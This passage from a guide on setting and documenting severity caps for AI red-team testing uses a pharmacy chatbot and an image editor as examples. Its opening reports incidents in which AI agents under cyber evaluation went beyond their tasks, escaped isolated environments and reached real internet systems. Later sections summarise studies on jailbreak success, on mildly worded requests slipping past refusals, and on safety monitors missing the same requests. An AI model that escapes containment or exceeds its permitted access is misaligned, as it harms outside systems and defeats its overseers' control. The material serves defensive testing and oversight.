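Both organisations changed how they test. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records. It promised to expand its continuous monitoring of test transcripts, improve its tools for investigating them and check outside partners more rigorously. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, also lists a temporary halt in AI training and organisational changes. AISI is building finer controls on which parts of the internet agents can reach, and its testers must now justify any internet access. It is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and will check that each task has a legitimate solution. In some runs, a faulty prompt had implied that the agent could succeed only by going outside the task.

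A cap on request severity would not have prevented the incidents, because the testers asked only for attacks on simulated targets. A cap on action severity would have prohibited the real attacks, but a limit written in a test plan doesn't stop an agent from exceeding it. Leaving out hacking tests would have prevented these particular incidents, but the testers would not have learned what the models can do. It also would not fix the underlying problem, because an agent with a milder task and open internet access can still go beyond its instructions. Protection has to come from containment, meaning technical barriers around the agent and people or software that watch it.

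Containment makes tests less realistic. An agent with no internet access can't use the tools and information a real attacker would have, so a fully isolated test may underestimate what the agent can do. Access to a short list of approved sites restores some of the realism. Monitoring barely reduces realism as long as it doesn't alter the agent's behaviour. Clear instructions about which systems are out of bounds are also easy to give, and Anthropic thinks they would probably have kept its models off the internet. But a criminal wouldn't give such instructions, so a test that includes them partly measures how well the agent obeys.

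Isolation can also fail. OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic began its review after this disclosure. Isolated tests therefore also need monitoring. AISI stopped its runs within about an hour of discovering the problem, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July.

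The pharmacy's assistant is far less capable than these agents, but even a level 1 probe could make it cancel a real customer's order. The testers' copy of the ordering system should therefore contain only invented customers and have no connection to payments or deliveries, so that they can try probes as severe as they need. Because the live system's permissions may have a fault that the copy lacks, they can finish with a few probes on the live system, using test accounts that can't touch other customers' orders, with someone watching who can switch the assistant off.

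## What tests below the cap show about failures above it

A pharmacy that caps its tests at level 2 still needs to know how its assistant would handle requests at levels 3 and 4. Its testers can extrapolate from milder tests, or they can use a proxy, which is a lawful or harmless task tested in place of one they aren't allowed to test. Both methods rest on assumptions that researchers have only begun to check.

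### From level 2 to levels 3 and 4

Suppose the pharmacy has repaired the faults from the earlier expected-loss example. Its testers send 300 independent probes at level 2, such as requests for a neighbour's list of medicines, and none succeeds. They can be 95% confident that the true failure rate at level 2 is below about 3/300, or 1%.

This result limits the failure rates at levels 3 and 4 only if the failure rate does not rise with severity. In symbols, f(3) and f(4) must be no greater than f(2). If that holds, both are also below 1%. In the example, levels 3 and 4 would add 8 and 20 units of loss per attempt if every attempt succeeded, so together they now add at most

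0.01 × (8 + 20) = 0.28.

Without the assumption, the maximum stays at 28, a hundred times as much.

A planner who doubts the assumption can use a weaker one, that the failure rate at levels 3 and 4 is at most k times the rate at level 2. The limit then becomes k × 0.28. With k = 3, it is 0.84, which is more than the assistant's total expected loss in the original example (0.655).

Failures are likely to become rarer as requests become more severe, because developers worry more about weapons than about insults, and because severe requests tend to contain alarming words that a model or filter can recognise. But an attacker with a severe goal also has more reason to disguise it.

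### Why 300 similar probes count for less

The 3/n rule applies to independent probes, and 300 rephrasings of one request are not independent. If the assistant recognises the first version as a request for someone else's records, it will probably recognise most of the others, so the 300 probes provide roughly as much evidence as one.

Statisticians correct for this with a "design effect". Suppose the testers write m versions of each request, and the results for versions of the same request have a correlation of ρ. Then n probes are worth roughly

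n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 10 requests in 30 versions each and ρ = 0.5, the 300 probes are worth about 19. If all of them are clean, the failure rate could still be about 15%, and levels 3 and 4 could add about 4.1 units of loss even if failures don't become more common with severity.

The testers can't estimate ρ from a test that found no failures, because every result is the same, so they have to take it from earlier tests or guess. Writing many different requests in a few versions each is safer than writing a few requests in many versions.

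### Experiments that vary severity

Testing the assumption requires changing the severity of a request while keeping its topic, wording and attack method the same. Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024) made an early attempt in *HarmLevelBench*. They wrote questions on seven topics at eight levels of harm, all beginning "How to", and sent them to Vicuna 13B v1.5, an old open model. They used seven methods, from simply asking the question to running automated jailbreaks.

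With simple or moderately complex attacks, the most harmful questions succeeded less often than milder ones. With the most complex attacks, severity had "close to no impact". Both findings are consistent with the assumption that the failure rate doesn't rise with severity. But the comparison holds only between attacks of equal strength. Human judges found that plain questions succeeded 33.9% of the time and the most effective attack succeeded every time, so passing every plain level 2 probe doesn't show how much a skilled attacker could get at level 4.

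The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest rise. It had 56 questions, seven at each level, so one answer could change a level's success rate by 14 percentage points.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), researchers at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, made a larger and more recent comparison in *RefusalBench*. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts about designing proteins. The prompts in each set gave the same task and differed only in the target protein. The first used a harmless human protein, the second a protein from a dangerous germ ("borderline"), and the third a toxin or a protein from an organism under the tightest controls ("dual-use"). The researchers sent each prompt five times to each of 19 models.

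The researchers also wrote 15 openly harmful requests that any well-calibrated model should refuse. The table gives combined refusal rates for 18 of the models and separate rates for seven of them. The combined rates exclude NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super 120B, which the researchers added later and scored with a different panel of judges.

| Model | Harmless protein | Borderline | Dual-use | Openly harmful request |
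|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 models combined | 20.0% | 33.6% | 41.8% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

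On average, refusals became more common as the risk rose, but in six of the 19 models the refusal rate fell at one of the two steps between the harmless and dual-use versions. The drop exceeded two percentage points only in GPT-5.5. DeepSeek V3.2 and several other models refused almost nothing at any level. The assumption may hold for these models, but that is not reassuring, because they would also fail nearly every mild probe.

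GPT-5.4 Mini is the most worrying case. It refused 42.1% of the dual-use prompts, which have a legitimate research purpose, but only 10.7% of the openly harmful ones. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because a panel of AI judges scored the main prompts, while the 15 harmful ones were scored by a simple search for refusal phrases. Even so, a tester who had seen only the first three columns would have expected a much higher refusal rate in the fourth.

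The dual-use prompts are also an imperfect test of the assumption, because answering a legitimate researcher isn't in itself a failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered most of the dual-use prompts and refused nearly all the openly harmful requests, which could be what its developer intended.

Refusals depended on the type of task as well as the risk. Anthropic's four models refused every borderline prompt in seven of the eight types of task, but only 35% in the eighth, which asked for software to analyse biological data. In an example of the independence problem, a tester who drew 300 probes from the other seven types would have seen only refusals and missed the type that usually got an answer.

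Some experiments change the wording of requests along with their severity. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) covers ten topics at five levels of harm, but its most harmful requests come from AdvBench, an existing test set, rather than from the same series as the milder ones. A jump in refusals at the top level could therefore be due to AdvBench's phrasing as much as to the greater harm.

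### Severe requests in mild wording

Wording alone can greatly change how often a model complies with harmful requests. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) prepared blunt, direct and indirect versions of 647 harmful requests, keeping the intent the same but varying how explicit the wording was. He sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, and counted it as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

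To check whether the indirect versions were just milder requests, Karne had two automated graders compare the answers with the original request. For 86% of the requests that the model refused in blunt form but answered in an indirect one, both graders rated at least one answer harmful.

The signal inside the model that normally accompanies harmful requests weakened when the wording became softer, even though the intent hadn't changed. The model seems to detect harm partly by how alarming a request sounds. That usually works, because severe requests often sound alarming, but it fails when someone describes a severe goal in mild terms.

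Karne's experiment shows how comparing unlike requests could mislead a tester, but not whether failures rise with severity, because he kept the harm constant. If the pharmacy tests with blunt requests for a neighbour's prescriptions and an attacker asks indirectly about poisons, the test doesn't measure the advantage the attacker gets from indirect wording. In the experiment, indirect wording raised the number of answered requests 28-fold. The same increase would raise the pharmacy's 1% limit to 28%, and the loss from 0.28 units to 7.84. The factor for the pharmacy could be much smaller, since the model in the experiment answered hardly any blunt requests.

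The pharmacy's testers can fix this with little effort and without raising the cap, by varying the wording of their level 2 probes as widely as an attacker would vary a level 4 request. For instance, a tester could pose as a worried friend who never directly asks what the neighbour takes but keeps inviting the assistant to mention it.

### Safeguards that mild probes don't reach

Varying the wording of tests below the cap doesn't help predict failures above it if severe requests are handled by different safeguards. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a benchmark's single refusal rate can come from three separate layers. A classifier may block the request before it reaches the model, the model may write a refusal, or a filter may remove the finished answer.

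The first layer, the provider's classifier, can block more requests than the model refuses. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5 and the model itself refused a further 6.2%, so the classifier accounted for nearly three-quarters of the refusals. Weidener and colleagues suspect that a standard filter also caused most of the refusals they recorded from Anthropic's models, because 99.8% of those refusals cited the same reason.

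A classifier that looks for weapons will normally ignore a request for an insulting limerick, so the pharmacy's level 1 and level 2 probes would test the model and the pharmacy's own instructions without setting off the classifier. If the classifier works well, these probes exaggerate the danger at level 4. If the pharmacy's connection to the model lacks the classifier, clean results at level 2 wouldn't reveal that it is missing.

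Testing each layer separately and multiplying the failure rates gives the combined rate only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the model complies with 10% of severe requests and the classifier misses 5% of severe requests. If the two failed independently, 0.5% of those requests would get past both.

Karne's results show why this is unsafe. He tested seven safety monitors, some of which read the text of a request and others the model's internal activity. Each caught a larger share of the requests that the model refused than of those it answered. The model refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in softer wording, and each monitor missed between 153 and 321 of them. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs of monitors, the two missed the same requests more often than chance would predict.

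The pharmacy can still use the two figures to calculate an upper limit on the overall failure rate. A request succeeds only if every layer fails, so the overall rate can't exceed that of the most reliable layer on the same requests. In the example, this gives 5% instead of 0.5%.

Better training may reduce the overlap. After Karne trained one of the monitors on requests in all three wordings, including harmless requests, the monitor caught 89% of the requests that the model answered, up from 24%. But a pharmacy that rents its model rarely knows how the supplier trained its filters, so it shouldn't assume that they fail independently.

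### How far the judge moves the result

The calculations so far depend on the judge's verdicts being correct. Wan and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving eight automated judges the same 1,040 answers, obtained with one attack on two older Llama models. One of the researchers also labelled every answer by hand and found success rates of 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. The automated judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

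All eight judges agreed on 928 answers, nearly all of which they rejected as unsuccessful. The 112 disputed answers included 39 of the 48 that the researcher had labelled as successes, so the judges agreed mainly on the easy cases.

The success rate also depended on the pass mark. One judge rated harm from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 or more counted as a success and 1.3% when only a 5 counted.

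Two of the judges ranked the two models' safety in opposite orders. The classifier from HarmBench, a public test of jailbreaks, put the success rate at 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while OpenAI's moderation tool put it at 3.5% and 7.7%. The human labels showed almost no difference between the models.

HarmBench's classifier missed many cases in which a model produced the misinformation requested, such as fake reviews. OpenAI's tool flagged many refusals as harmful, mostly replies to requests about bombs or other weapons, because it checked only the answer and responded to the subject matter. Either error could make the failure rate appear to rise with severity when it doesn't, because the first undercounts mild failures and the second overcounts severe ones. A judge that overcounted mild failures or missed severe ones could hide a real rise.

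Missed failures also raise the limits in the worked example. HarmBench's classifier missed 21 of the 48 attacks that a human labelled successful. If the pharmacy's judge missed the same share, 300 clean verdicts would limit the failure rate to about 1.8% instead of 1%, and the expected loss at levels 3 and 4 to about 0.50 instead of 0.28. OpenAI's tool missed 35, and a judge that missed that share would raise the limits to about 3.7% and 1.03. These corrections are rough, because one person assigned all the labels and might have made mistakes.

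Some disagreements are about what counts as a failure. According to *CourtGuard* (2026), HarmBench counts an answer only if it is an unambiguous example of the harmful behaviour, while judges that follow a written policy often count any practical help, even with a disclaimer. In an extreme case of this gap, humans judged that Belkhiter and colleagues' most effective attack had succeeded on all 56 questions, but an AI judge found full compliance on only 13.

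Even a careful human may apply different standards at different severity levels. Under Wan and colleagues' labeling guideline, a response to a request about weapons or hacking counted as a successful attack if it listed steps, even if the steps wouldn't work, while fake news counted only if it could plausibly cause harm. This caution about grave subjects is sensible, but it means a 2% failure rate for weapons and a 2% failure rate for fake news don't measure the same thing.

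Level 2 probes have the advantage that testers can score them with near certainty by filling a copy of the pharmacy's records with invented customers. A program can then check whether an answer contains the medicines recorded for the neighbour. The remaining doubt is how much a level 2 result shows about level 4.

### A child wearing glasses

The image editor is harder to test because the law forbids anyone from trying to produce CSAM, even as a test. Testers can instead use a harmless subject that poses a similar technical challenge.

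The earlier experiment with filtered training data took this approach. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev, Redmiles and colleagues (2025) asked whether removing pictures of children from a model's training data can prevent the model from producing CSAM. They used "child wearing glasses" as their proxy because, like CSAM, it requires a model to combine two things that may have appeared only separately in its training data. They chose glasses because glasses, like nudity, can affect how recognisable a person is and whether viewers see a child, but raise no ethical concern.

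Researchers used two public collections of captioned pictures, one with 2.3 million images and the other with 34.3 million. For each collection, they trained one image model on everything and another on what remained after an automated filter removed pictures of children. The filter found about 94% of those pictures in the smaller collection and 87% in the larger, so by their estimates at least 9,800 remained in the smaller and about 519,000 in the larger.

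Paid raters then rated how confident they were that each image the models produced showed a child wearing glasses. The researchers used these ratings to calculate the chance of success on one attempt. They then used the formula for repeated attempts to calculate Q, the smallest number of attempts that gives a 95% or greater chance of at least one success.

For the filtered models, Q was 12 with the smaller collection and 9 with the larger. A Q of 12 corresponds to success on a little over a fifth of attempts. When software searched for better prompts, Q fell to 9 and 7, respectively. Filtering made the task harder, but anyone willing to spend a few minutes could still do it.

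Filtering had a clearer effect on apparent age. The children in the filtered models' pictures looked about 15 on average, compared with about seven and a half for the unfiltered models. When the researchers trained the filtered models further, most of the protection disappeared. The filtered models then took as many attempts as the unfiltered model with the larger collection, and one more with the smaller.

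The researchers used a different proxy to study a perfect filter on training data. Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image model, is older than the Pokémon character Sprigatito, so its training data can't have included pictures of the character. No prompt produced Sprigatito. After the researchers trained the model on pictures of the character, 87 of 100 attempts showed it wearing glasses. Even a perfect filter would therefore give little protection once people can download a model and retrain it.

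### What the glasses can't show

Creţu and colleagues state that they can't confirm whether their proxy behaves like CSAM, since the only direct check would be illegal. Nearly all their pictures contained a face, and any visible bodies were clothed. CSAM is more complex, and a model that can add glasses to a child may not be able to produce the illegal combination, so the proxy could exaggerate the danger in that respect.

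The researchers' results could also understate how easily a larger model would combine ideas. Their models were small by commercial standards, and the one with more training data needed fewer attempts.

Whether the result applies also depends on the training data. The researchers removed pictures of children but kept pictures of glasses, which corresponds to a developer who leaves sexual images in the training data. If the developer has also removed most of those, the result doesn't apply directly, because the model would have seen few images of either kind.

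A bad result is more useful than a good one. If a model produces the harmless combination within a dozen attempts, its developer can't rely on filtering alone. But needing a thousand attempts doesn't prove the model safe because, as Creţu and colleagues note, offenders may be patient and well equipped, and testers can't try every possible prompt.

A proxy can also raise its own ethical problems. In one part of the study, the researchers trained models to reproduce the faces of three child actors, using photographs from the actors' social media accounts. They never published the pictures and planned to delete the models, but later wondered whether they should have bought stock photographs instead. They thought it would have been best to ask the children and their parents.

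### Ability and refusal need different proxies

The glasses test shows what an image model can draw. It doesn't show whether a finished image editor would refuse an illegal request, because no well-designed editor would refuse to draw a child with glasses. The same is true of many harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks.

A request about a harmless human protein involves the same steps as the dual-use version, so it fairly tests whether a model can do the work. But using the harmless requests to predict how often Claude Opus 4.6 would refuse the dual-use ones would have led to a large underestimate, because it refused only a third of the harmless requests and all the dual-use ones.

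To test refusal, the pharmacy could use a harmless marker. It might invent a medicine, write a confidential information sheet about it, and instruct the assistant never to reveal the contents. The testers could try any number of disguises, ciphers and long conversations. If a sentence from the sheet appears in an answer, the attack has got past the instruction. The marker works like the "flag" in a bank's penetration test.

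This method lets testers attack at full strength while keeping the severity of the test close to zero. A simple text search can be used to check whether an attack succeeded, nobody has to read anything distressing, and a leaked log would contain only facts about a fictional medicine.

But the marker tests whether the assistant follows the pharmacy's instruction. It doesn't test the supplier's safeguards against weapons, because the model has never learned to treat the invented medicine as dangerous and a chemical-weapons classifier won't flag it. An attack that extracts the sheet might fail completely against a request for nerve gas, while one that doesn't extract it might still succeed on the weapon if the assistant follows the pharmacy's instruction more reliably than its general training.

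A supplier could build a closer match to its weapons defences by training a copy of its model to refuse some harmless subject, using the same methods as for weapons, and adding a classifier for that subject. Testers could then attack the complete set of defences without producing anything dangerous. The result would still depend on whether the supplier had put as much effort into the defences for the harmless subject as into those for weapons.

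The image editor's owner can also test some real safeguards without a proxy. If the editor blocks sexual edits whenever its software detects a child, ordinary photographs of clothed children are enough to test the detector. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 methods of detecting children in captioned pictures. On one test collection, the best method missed about 6% of the pictures with children and wrongly flagged 35% of those without. An owner who relies on such a detector should know both error rates for its own customers' photographs.

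Suppose the editor also wrongly complies with 10% of requests to undress consenting adults, and its detector misses 6% of children. If the two safeguards fail independently, both will fail on 0.6% of the illegal requests. But a photograph that confuses one safeguard may also confuse the other, so a more cautious upper limit is 6%, the failure rate of the more reliable safeguard. That limit holds if both safeguards perform as well on the illegal requests as they did in the lawful tests.

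### Checking proxies against real material

Lawful testers can't determine whether results from tests below the cap hold above it. Mai and colleagues write that testers usually substitute adult nudity or ordinary pictures of children for CSAM, and consenting adults for victims of NCII. The paper gives two reasons why the results may not carry over. A model may store the illegal content differently in its weights from the harmless substitute. Offenders may also adapt models in ways that a test with harmless material can't imitate.

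These differences could lead researchers to overstate how well a safeguard works or to miss an important way it fails. For example, a tool that detects models specialised in adult nudity might fail to detect a model that an offender has adapted with different methods and material.

Mai and colleagues propose that researchers first work out the conditions under which a proxy is reliable. Once the British testing defence takes effect, authorised organisations could repeat the same procedure on real material.

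Checking a proxy test against the illegal test it stands in for could be valuable even if only a few bodies are allowed to do it. Suppose an authorised tester runs both tests on 20 image models. If the models that do badly on the proxy also do badly on the real test, hundreds of companies could use the proxy on their own products without handling illegal images. If the two sets of results are unrelated, companies would know not to rely on the proxy.

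One successful check wouldn't show that a proxy will keep working. A developer who knew that testers used glasses could make its model bad at drawing glasses without reducing the real danger. The proxy might also stop tracking the danger in new kinds of model. The authorised tester would therefore have to repeat the comparison from time to time and keep some proxies secret.

For weapons and poisons, suppliers can already make this comparison, because the law generally allows them to run the severe tests. A supplier could send matched requests at levels 2, 3 and 4, with the same attacks and equally varied wording, and publish the ratio of the failure rates. That ratio is the k in the pharmacy's calculation. If the supplier found that failures at levels 3 and 4 were at most half as common as at level 2, the pharmacy could lower its limit from 0.28 to 0.14. The pharmacy would need a new ratio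 after fine-tuning the model.

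## How to document a cap

Suppose the pharmacy's testers send 2,000 independent probes, 1,700 at level 1 and 300 at level 2, and find no failures. By the 3/n rule, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.18% at level 1 and below 1% at level 2. The rule gives no bound for levels they didn't test. If the report says only "no failures found", a manager could easily conclude that the assistant is safe, which is much more than the tests support.

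| Level | Probes | Failures | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,700 | 0 | 0.18% |
| 2 | 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 3 | 0 | – | No limit |
| 4 | 0 | – | No limit |

The report would be just as true of an assistant that told anyone who asked how to poison a relative.

The Technology Coalition advises readers to treat missing context as a limit on what they can conclude from results. For example, 500 harmful outputs is a rate of 50% in 1,000 attempts but 0.005% in 10 million. The cap is part of this context. Planners should write it down before the tests begin, because a team that sets its cap afterwards can set it just low enough to exclude embarrassing failures.

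### Rules of engagement

Penetration testers already work from a document like this, called the rules of engagement. It authorises them to do things the organisation normally forbids, such as breaking into its systems. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) provides a template for US federal agencies, and other organisations may also use it.

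The template has a section for the systems testers may attack and an "exclude list" of those they may not. An organisation might exclude its payroll database, for instance, because it can't risk a breakdown. The plan should also state any forbidden activities "in a way that leaves no room for interpretation". The test team's leader and the organisation's senior management both sign the rules. A tester who wants to depart from them normally needs written permission from the person who signed.

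Most of this carries over to AI, but the exclude list needs more work. A tester knows whether she is attacking a payroll database because it has a name and a network address. "Severe content" has no such identifiers, and two careful testers could interpret it differently and stop at quite different points, so the record of a cap has to begin with a severity scale.

### What the record should contain

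Every level of the scale needs a definition and an example, and the planner should decide borderline cases in advance. For example, the pharmacy might count help with a forged prescription as level 3 whenever the drug is an opioid.

The record should then cover requests, outputs and actions separately, and state whether the cap applies to each message or to the whole task.

The documentation lists the cap for each category of harm and the number of probes sent at each level. The numbers matter because a plan may allow level 3 probes about overdoses and the testers may send only two. Readers also need to know who or what produced the probes. The Technology Coalition notes that experts working by hand can find new kinds of attack but generally don't aim for statistically representative results. If an expert tries 300 ideas and none works, that is encouraging, but her ideas aren't a random sample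 of what attackers do, so testers can't use the 3/n rule to derive a failure rate from them.

The reason for each cap should be longer than one word so that readers can judge whether it still holds. The table covers the five usual reasons.

| Reason | What to write down | What would reopen the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The offence, the country and the lawyer's advice | A new offence, exemption or authorisation |
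| Ethics | Who the test could harm, and which alternatives the planner considered | Consent, or a method that avoids the harm |
| Relevance | What the application adds to the harm | A new model, tool or group of users |
| Cost | The price of the tests left out | A larger budget or cheaper judging |
| Containment | What could escape from the test, and how | A more secure test environment |

Planners should be careful about giving "law" as the reason for a cap, because it tends to end the discussion. If the pharmacy skips probes about poisons "for legal reasons" when it really doesn't want to pay a toxicologist, readers will think nobody can fix the gap.

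The record should name the person who approved the cap and the people who advised on it. Scarfone and colleagues recommend always involving lawyers in intrusive tests. They add that if another company owns part of the network, that company usually has to agree in writing as well. For the pharmacy, this company is the model's supplier.

The manager who wants to launch the product shouldn't approve the cap alone. Under Europe's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), large developers of general-purpose AI can meet the requirement on responsibilities partly by ensuring that the executive who oversees risk assessment isn't also in charge of research or products. The code's safety chapter addresses providers of the most advanced models, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, so it doesn't cover the pharmacy. The pharmacy can still borrow the idea by having its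 head of patient safety sign the cap.

If the pharmacy relies on a proxy or on the supplier's tests for severities above the cap, the record should identify them and the model version they apply to. It should also state the untested range, so that readers don't have to work it out from the caps.

Before anyone writes an advertisement, it also helps to list the claims that the results can't support. After the 2,000 clean probes, the pharmacy could truthfully report no failures in 300 probes at level 2. It couldn't claim that the assistant refuses dangerous requests or is safer than a rival's assistant tested under a different cap.

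Comparisons with last year's results can mislead in the same way. In the earlier expected-loss example, 4.3% of all attempts succeeded, but almost 4.6% of attempts at levels 1 and 2 did. If the pharmacy's tests had the same mix, lowering the cap from level 4 to level 2 would make the assistant look slightly worse even though it hadn't changed. For this kind of reason, the Technology Coalition suggests that companies disclose material changes in method and coverage between reports.

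### When to reopen the decision

A cap can become wrong even if the test plan stays the same. The *Code of Practice* addresses a similar problem by requiring a developer to explain why it considers a model's risks acceptable and to describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The developer must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to think the explanation has been seriously weakened. Examples of such grounds include further training, access to more tools, a material change in how people use the model, and a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one.

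Most of these events have an equivalent at the pharmacy, such as giving the assistant memory between visits or opening the chat window to teenagers. The supplier might also replace the model without much notice, so the pharmacy should ask for a contract that requires advance warning and record the model version at every test.

A change in the law matters more for the image editor. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* calls for state laws to include a safe harbour for good-faith work to prevent CSAM. If a state adopted one, the editor's owner would need to ask its lawyers again which tests it could run there, although federal law would still apply.

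Under the *Code of Practice*, a developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the change. The developer must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The pharmacy could likewise give its cap an expiry date, so that the cap would be reviewed even after gradual changes that nobody recognised as events.

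Each revision should have a number, a date and a reason. The US General Services Administration does this in *Conducting Penetration Test Exercises* (2022). Its revision history for 2015 records which employee updated the rules-of-engagement template, that he added ideas from cloud computing, and which pages he changed.

### When to stop, and what to do with illegal material

The record also needs instructions for when something goes wrong. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that testers and the client agree in advance on what counts as an incident, who stops the test and who may restart it. They note that testers often suspend work only on the systems involved. For example, if a test order reached a real customer, the pharmacy would stop testing orders but could keep testing for insulting limericks.

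A stopping rule helps only if someone notices the problem, which took AISI three days. The record should include who monitors the test and how often they check the logs. Logging the time, tester, tool and exact input for every probe also lets staff distinguish a test from a real attack at the same time.

Illegal material needs its own procedure, even in tests that don't seek it. The Technology Coalition advises companies to set up policies and reporting pathways in advance. If a tester asks the image editor for a family on a beach and gets a sexual image of a child, she should stop and call the person named in the record. That person restricts access to the file and contacts the company's lawyer. The tester shouldn't send the image to a colleague for a second opinion, because distributing it is an offence too.

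The lawyer then decides whether the federal reporting duty applies. That duty doesn't require platforms to monitor their users, but a platform that inspects more may learn more. The law firm Traverse Legal therefore advises companies in *Does My AI Company Have to Report Illegal Content* to plan inspection and reporting together. The Integrity Institute's *Integrity Case Study* notes that some companies may hesitate to look for CSAM because they fear for their reputation. A red team can't avoid looking, because its job is to inspect outputs.

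An ordinary report to NCMEC could waste investigators' time if the person reported was an employee running a planned test. The Technology Coalition's members have therefore written a separate template for material from red teaming, according to its *Annual transparency report 2025* (2026). The template makes clear that the image came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim. A second template covers other AI-generated CSAM and records details such as the prompts and outputs. A third, for material found in training data, is in preparation. None of them exempts anyone from the law, so the editor's owner can't use the red-team template to make a prohibited test lawful.

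When the company publishes its figures, it should separate incidents found in testing from those in customers' use. The coalition encourages AI developers to do this in *Transparency reporting for generative AI*, an addendum to its framework for transparency reports. Suppose a company sends NCMEC 12 reports in one year, 4 from tests and 8 from customers' use. The next year it tests more and sends 14, 10 from tests and 4 from customers' use. Incidents among customers have halved, but without the breakdown the company would look worse because its total has risen.

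Finally, the record should say how long the company keeps each kind of material:

- The record of the cap should last for years, since readers may need it after an incident. Developers that follow the EU code keep detailed records for at least ten years, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a guide on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu.
- Full copies of dangerous answers should last only until the pharmacy has confirmed the repair.
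- For illegal material that a company has reported, the law sets the period, so the lawyer should enter it.

Deleting a file may not destroy it, because recovery software can often restore it. Scarfone and colleagues describe stronger methods, from overwriting the data to shredding the disk. Some organisations also bar outside testers from the data after the testers deliver their final report. In that case, someone from the organisation should check that the testers have wiped their machines.

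### A complete entry for the pharmacy

The following record is invented. It assumes a US chain that uses its supplier's model without modifying it. A real record would give people's names as well as their jobs.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4.2 of the assistant, on the supplier's August 2026 model, with all filters on |
| Test dates | 7 to 18 September 2026 |
| Scale | Levels 1 to 4, with definitions and examples attached. Help with forging an opioid prescription counts as level 3 |
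| Requests | The caps in the next table, applied to whole conversations |
| Outputs | No cap, because testers can't control the answers. If an answer exceeds the cap for its category, the tester ends the conversation |
| Actions | Up to level 3 on a copy of the ordering system with invented customers. Only harmless orders from test accounts on the live system |
| Approval | The head of patient safety, on 1 September, advised by a toxicologist, a psychiatrist and the company's lawyer. The supplier gave written permission |
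| Evidence from outside | The supplier's published tests for weapons, extremist content and child safety, on the same model with similar filters |
| Untested range | Insults and hate above level 2. All requests about mass-casualty weapons or child sexual abuse |
| Claims the results can't support | That the assistant refuses weapons requests, that it is safe at every severity, or that it is safer than a product tested under other caps |
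| Events that reopen the decision | A new model, fine-tuning, a new tool, memory between visits, access for teenagers, a serious incident or a relevant change in the law. Otherwise, review by 1 March 2027 |
| Stopping | The test manager checks the logs every hour. She halts the relevant tests if one affects a real customer or system, and only the head of patient safety may restart them |
| Illegal material | The tester stops and calls the lawyer, who decides whether to report it and to whom |
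| Retention | This record and all verdicts for ten years. Full harmful answers until an engineer confirms the repair, with access for two people. Reported material for as long as the law requires |

Each category's cap follows the reasoning in the earlier section on fitting caps to the application. The last column gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate if no probe at the highest permitted level succeeds.

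| Harm | Cap | Reason | Independent probes at the cap | Limit if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdose, self-harm and poisoning | Level 3 | Anything graver counts as a weapon | 300 | 1% |
| Disclosure of prescription records | Level 3 | Covers the full range of plausible harm | 300 | 1% |
| Wrong or malicious orders | Level 3 | Covers the full range of plausible harm | 300 | 1% |
| Insults and hate | Level 2 | Relevance: the assistant adds little to extremist content | 100 | 3% |
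| Mass-casualty weapons | No probes | Relevance and cost: the assistant adds almost nothing, and judging needs specialists | 0 | No limit |
| Child sexual abuse | No probes | Relevance and ethics: the assistant makes no images, and such tests distress staff | 0 | No limit |

The last row is useful, even though it may look unnecessary for a pharmacy. Without it, readers couldn't tell whether the planner had decided against testing that category or had never thought about it.

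The planner's entry gives critics the details they need to challenge the caps, though it doesn't prove that the caps are right. A critic might object, for example, that the pharmacy trusts its supplier too much or that 100 probes about hate are too few.

### A faulty entry

Many of the same tests could appear in a report with a single line about their limits: "High-severity content out of scope."

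The first problem is the word "high". On the pharmacy's own scale, it could mean level 4 alone or levels 3 and 4 together. With the invented figures from the expected-loss example, tests up to level 3 would cover about 39% of the expected loss, and tests up to level 2 only about 14.5%. Readers used to other scales could also misread the word. Instructions for mass violence rate only as medium on Microsoft's scale, so some readers might believe that the pharmacy had tested them. Biased hiring recommendations can rate as high on Promptfoo's scale, so others might think that the pharmacy had left them out.

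"Content" is just as unclear. It might mean what testers asked or what the assistant answered, and it probably doesn't include actions. So a reader can't tell whether anyone checked that the assistant won't cancel a diabetic's insulin.

The single line also omits the reason for the cap, who approved it and any substitute evidence. A reader therefore can't tell whether the supplier has tested the model thoroughly for weapons risks or the testers ran out of time.

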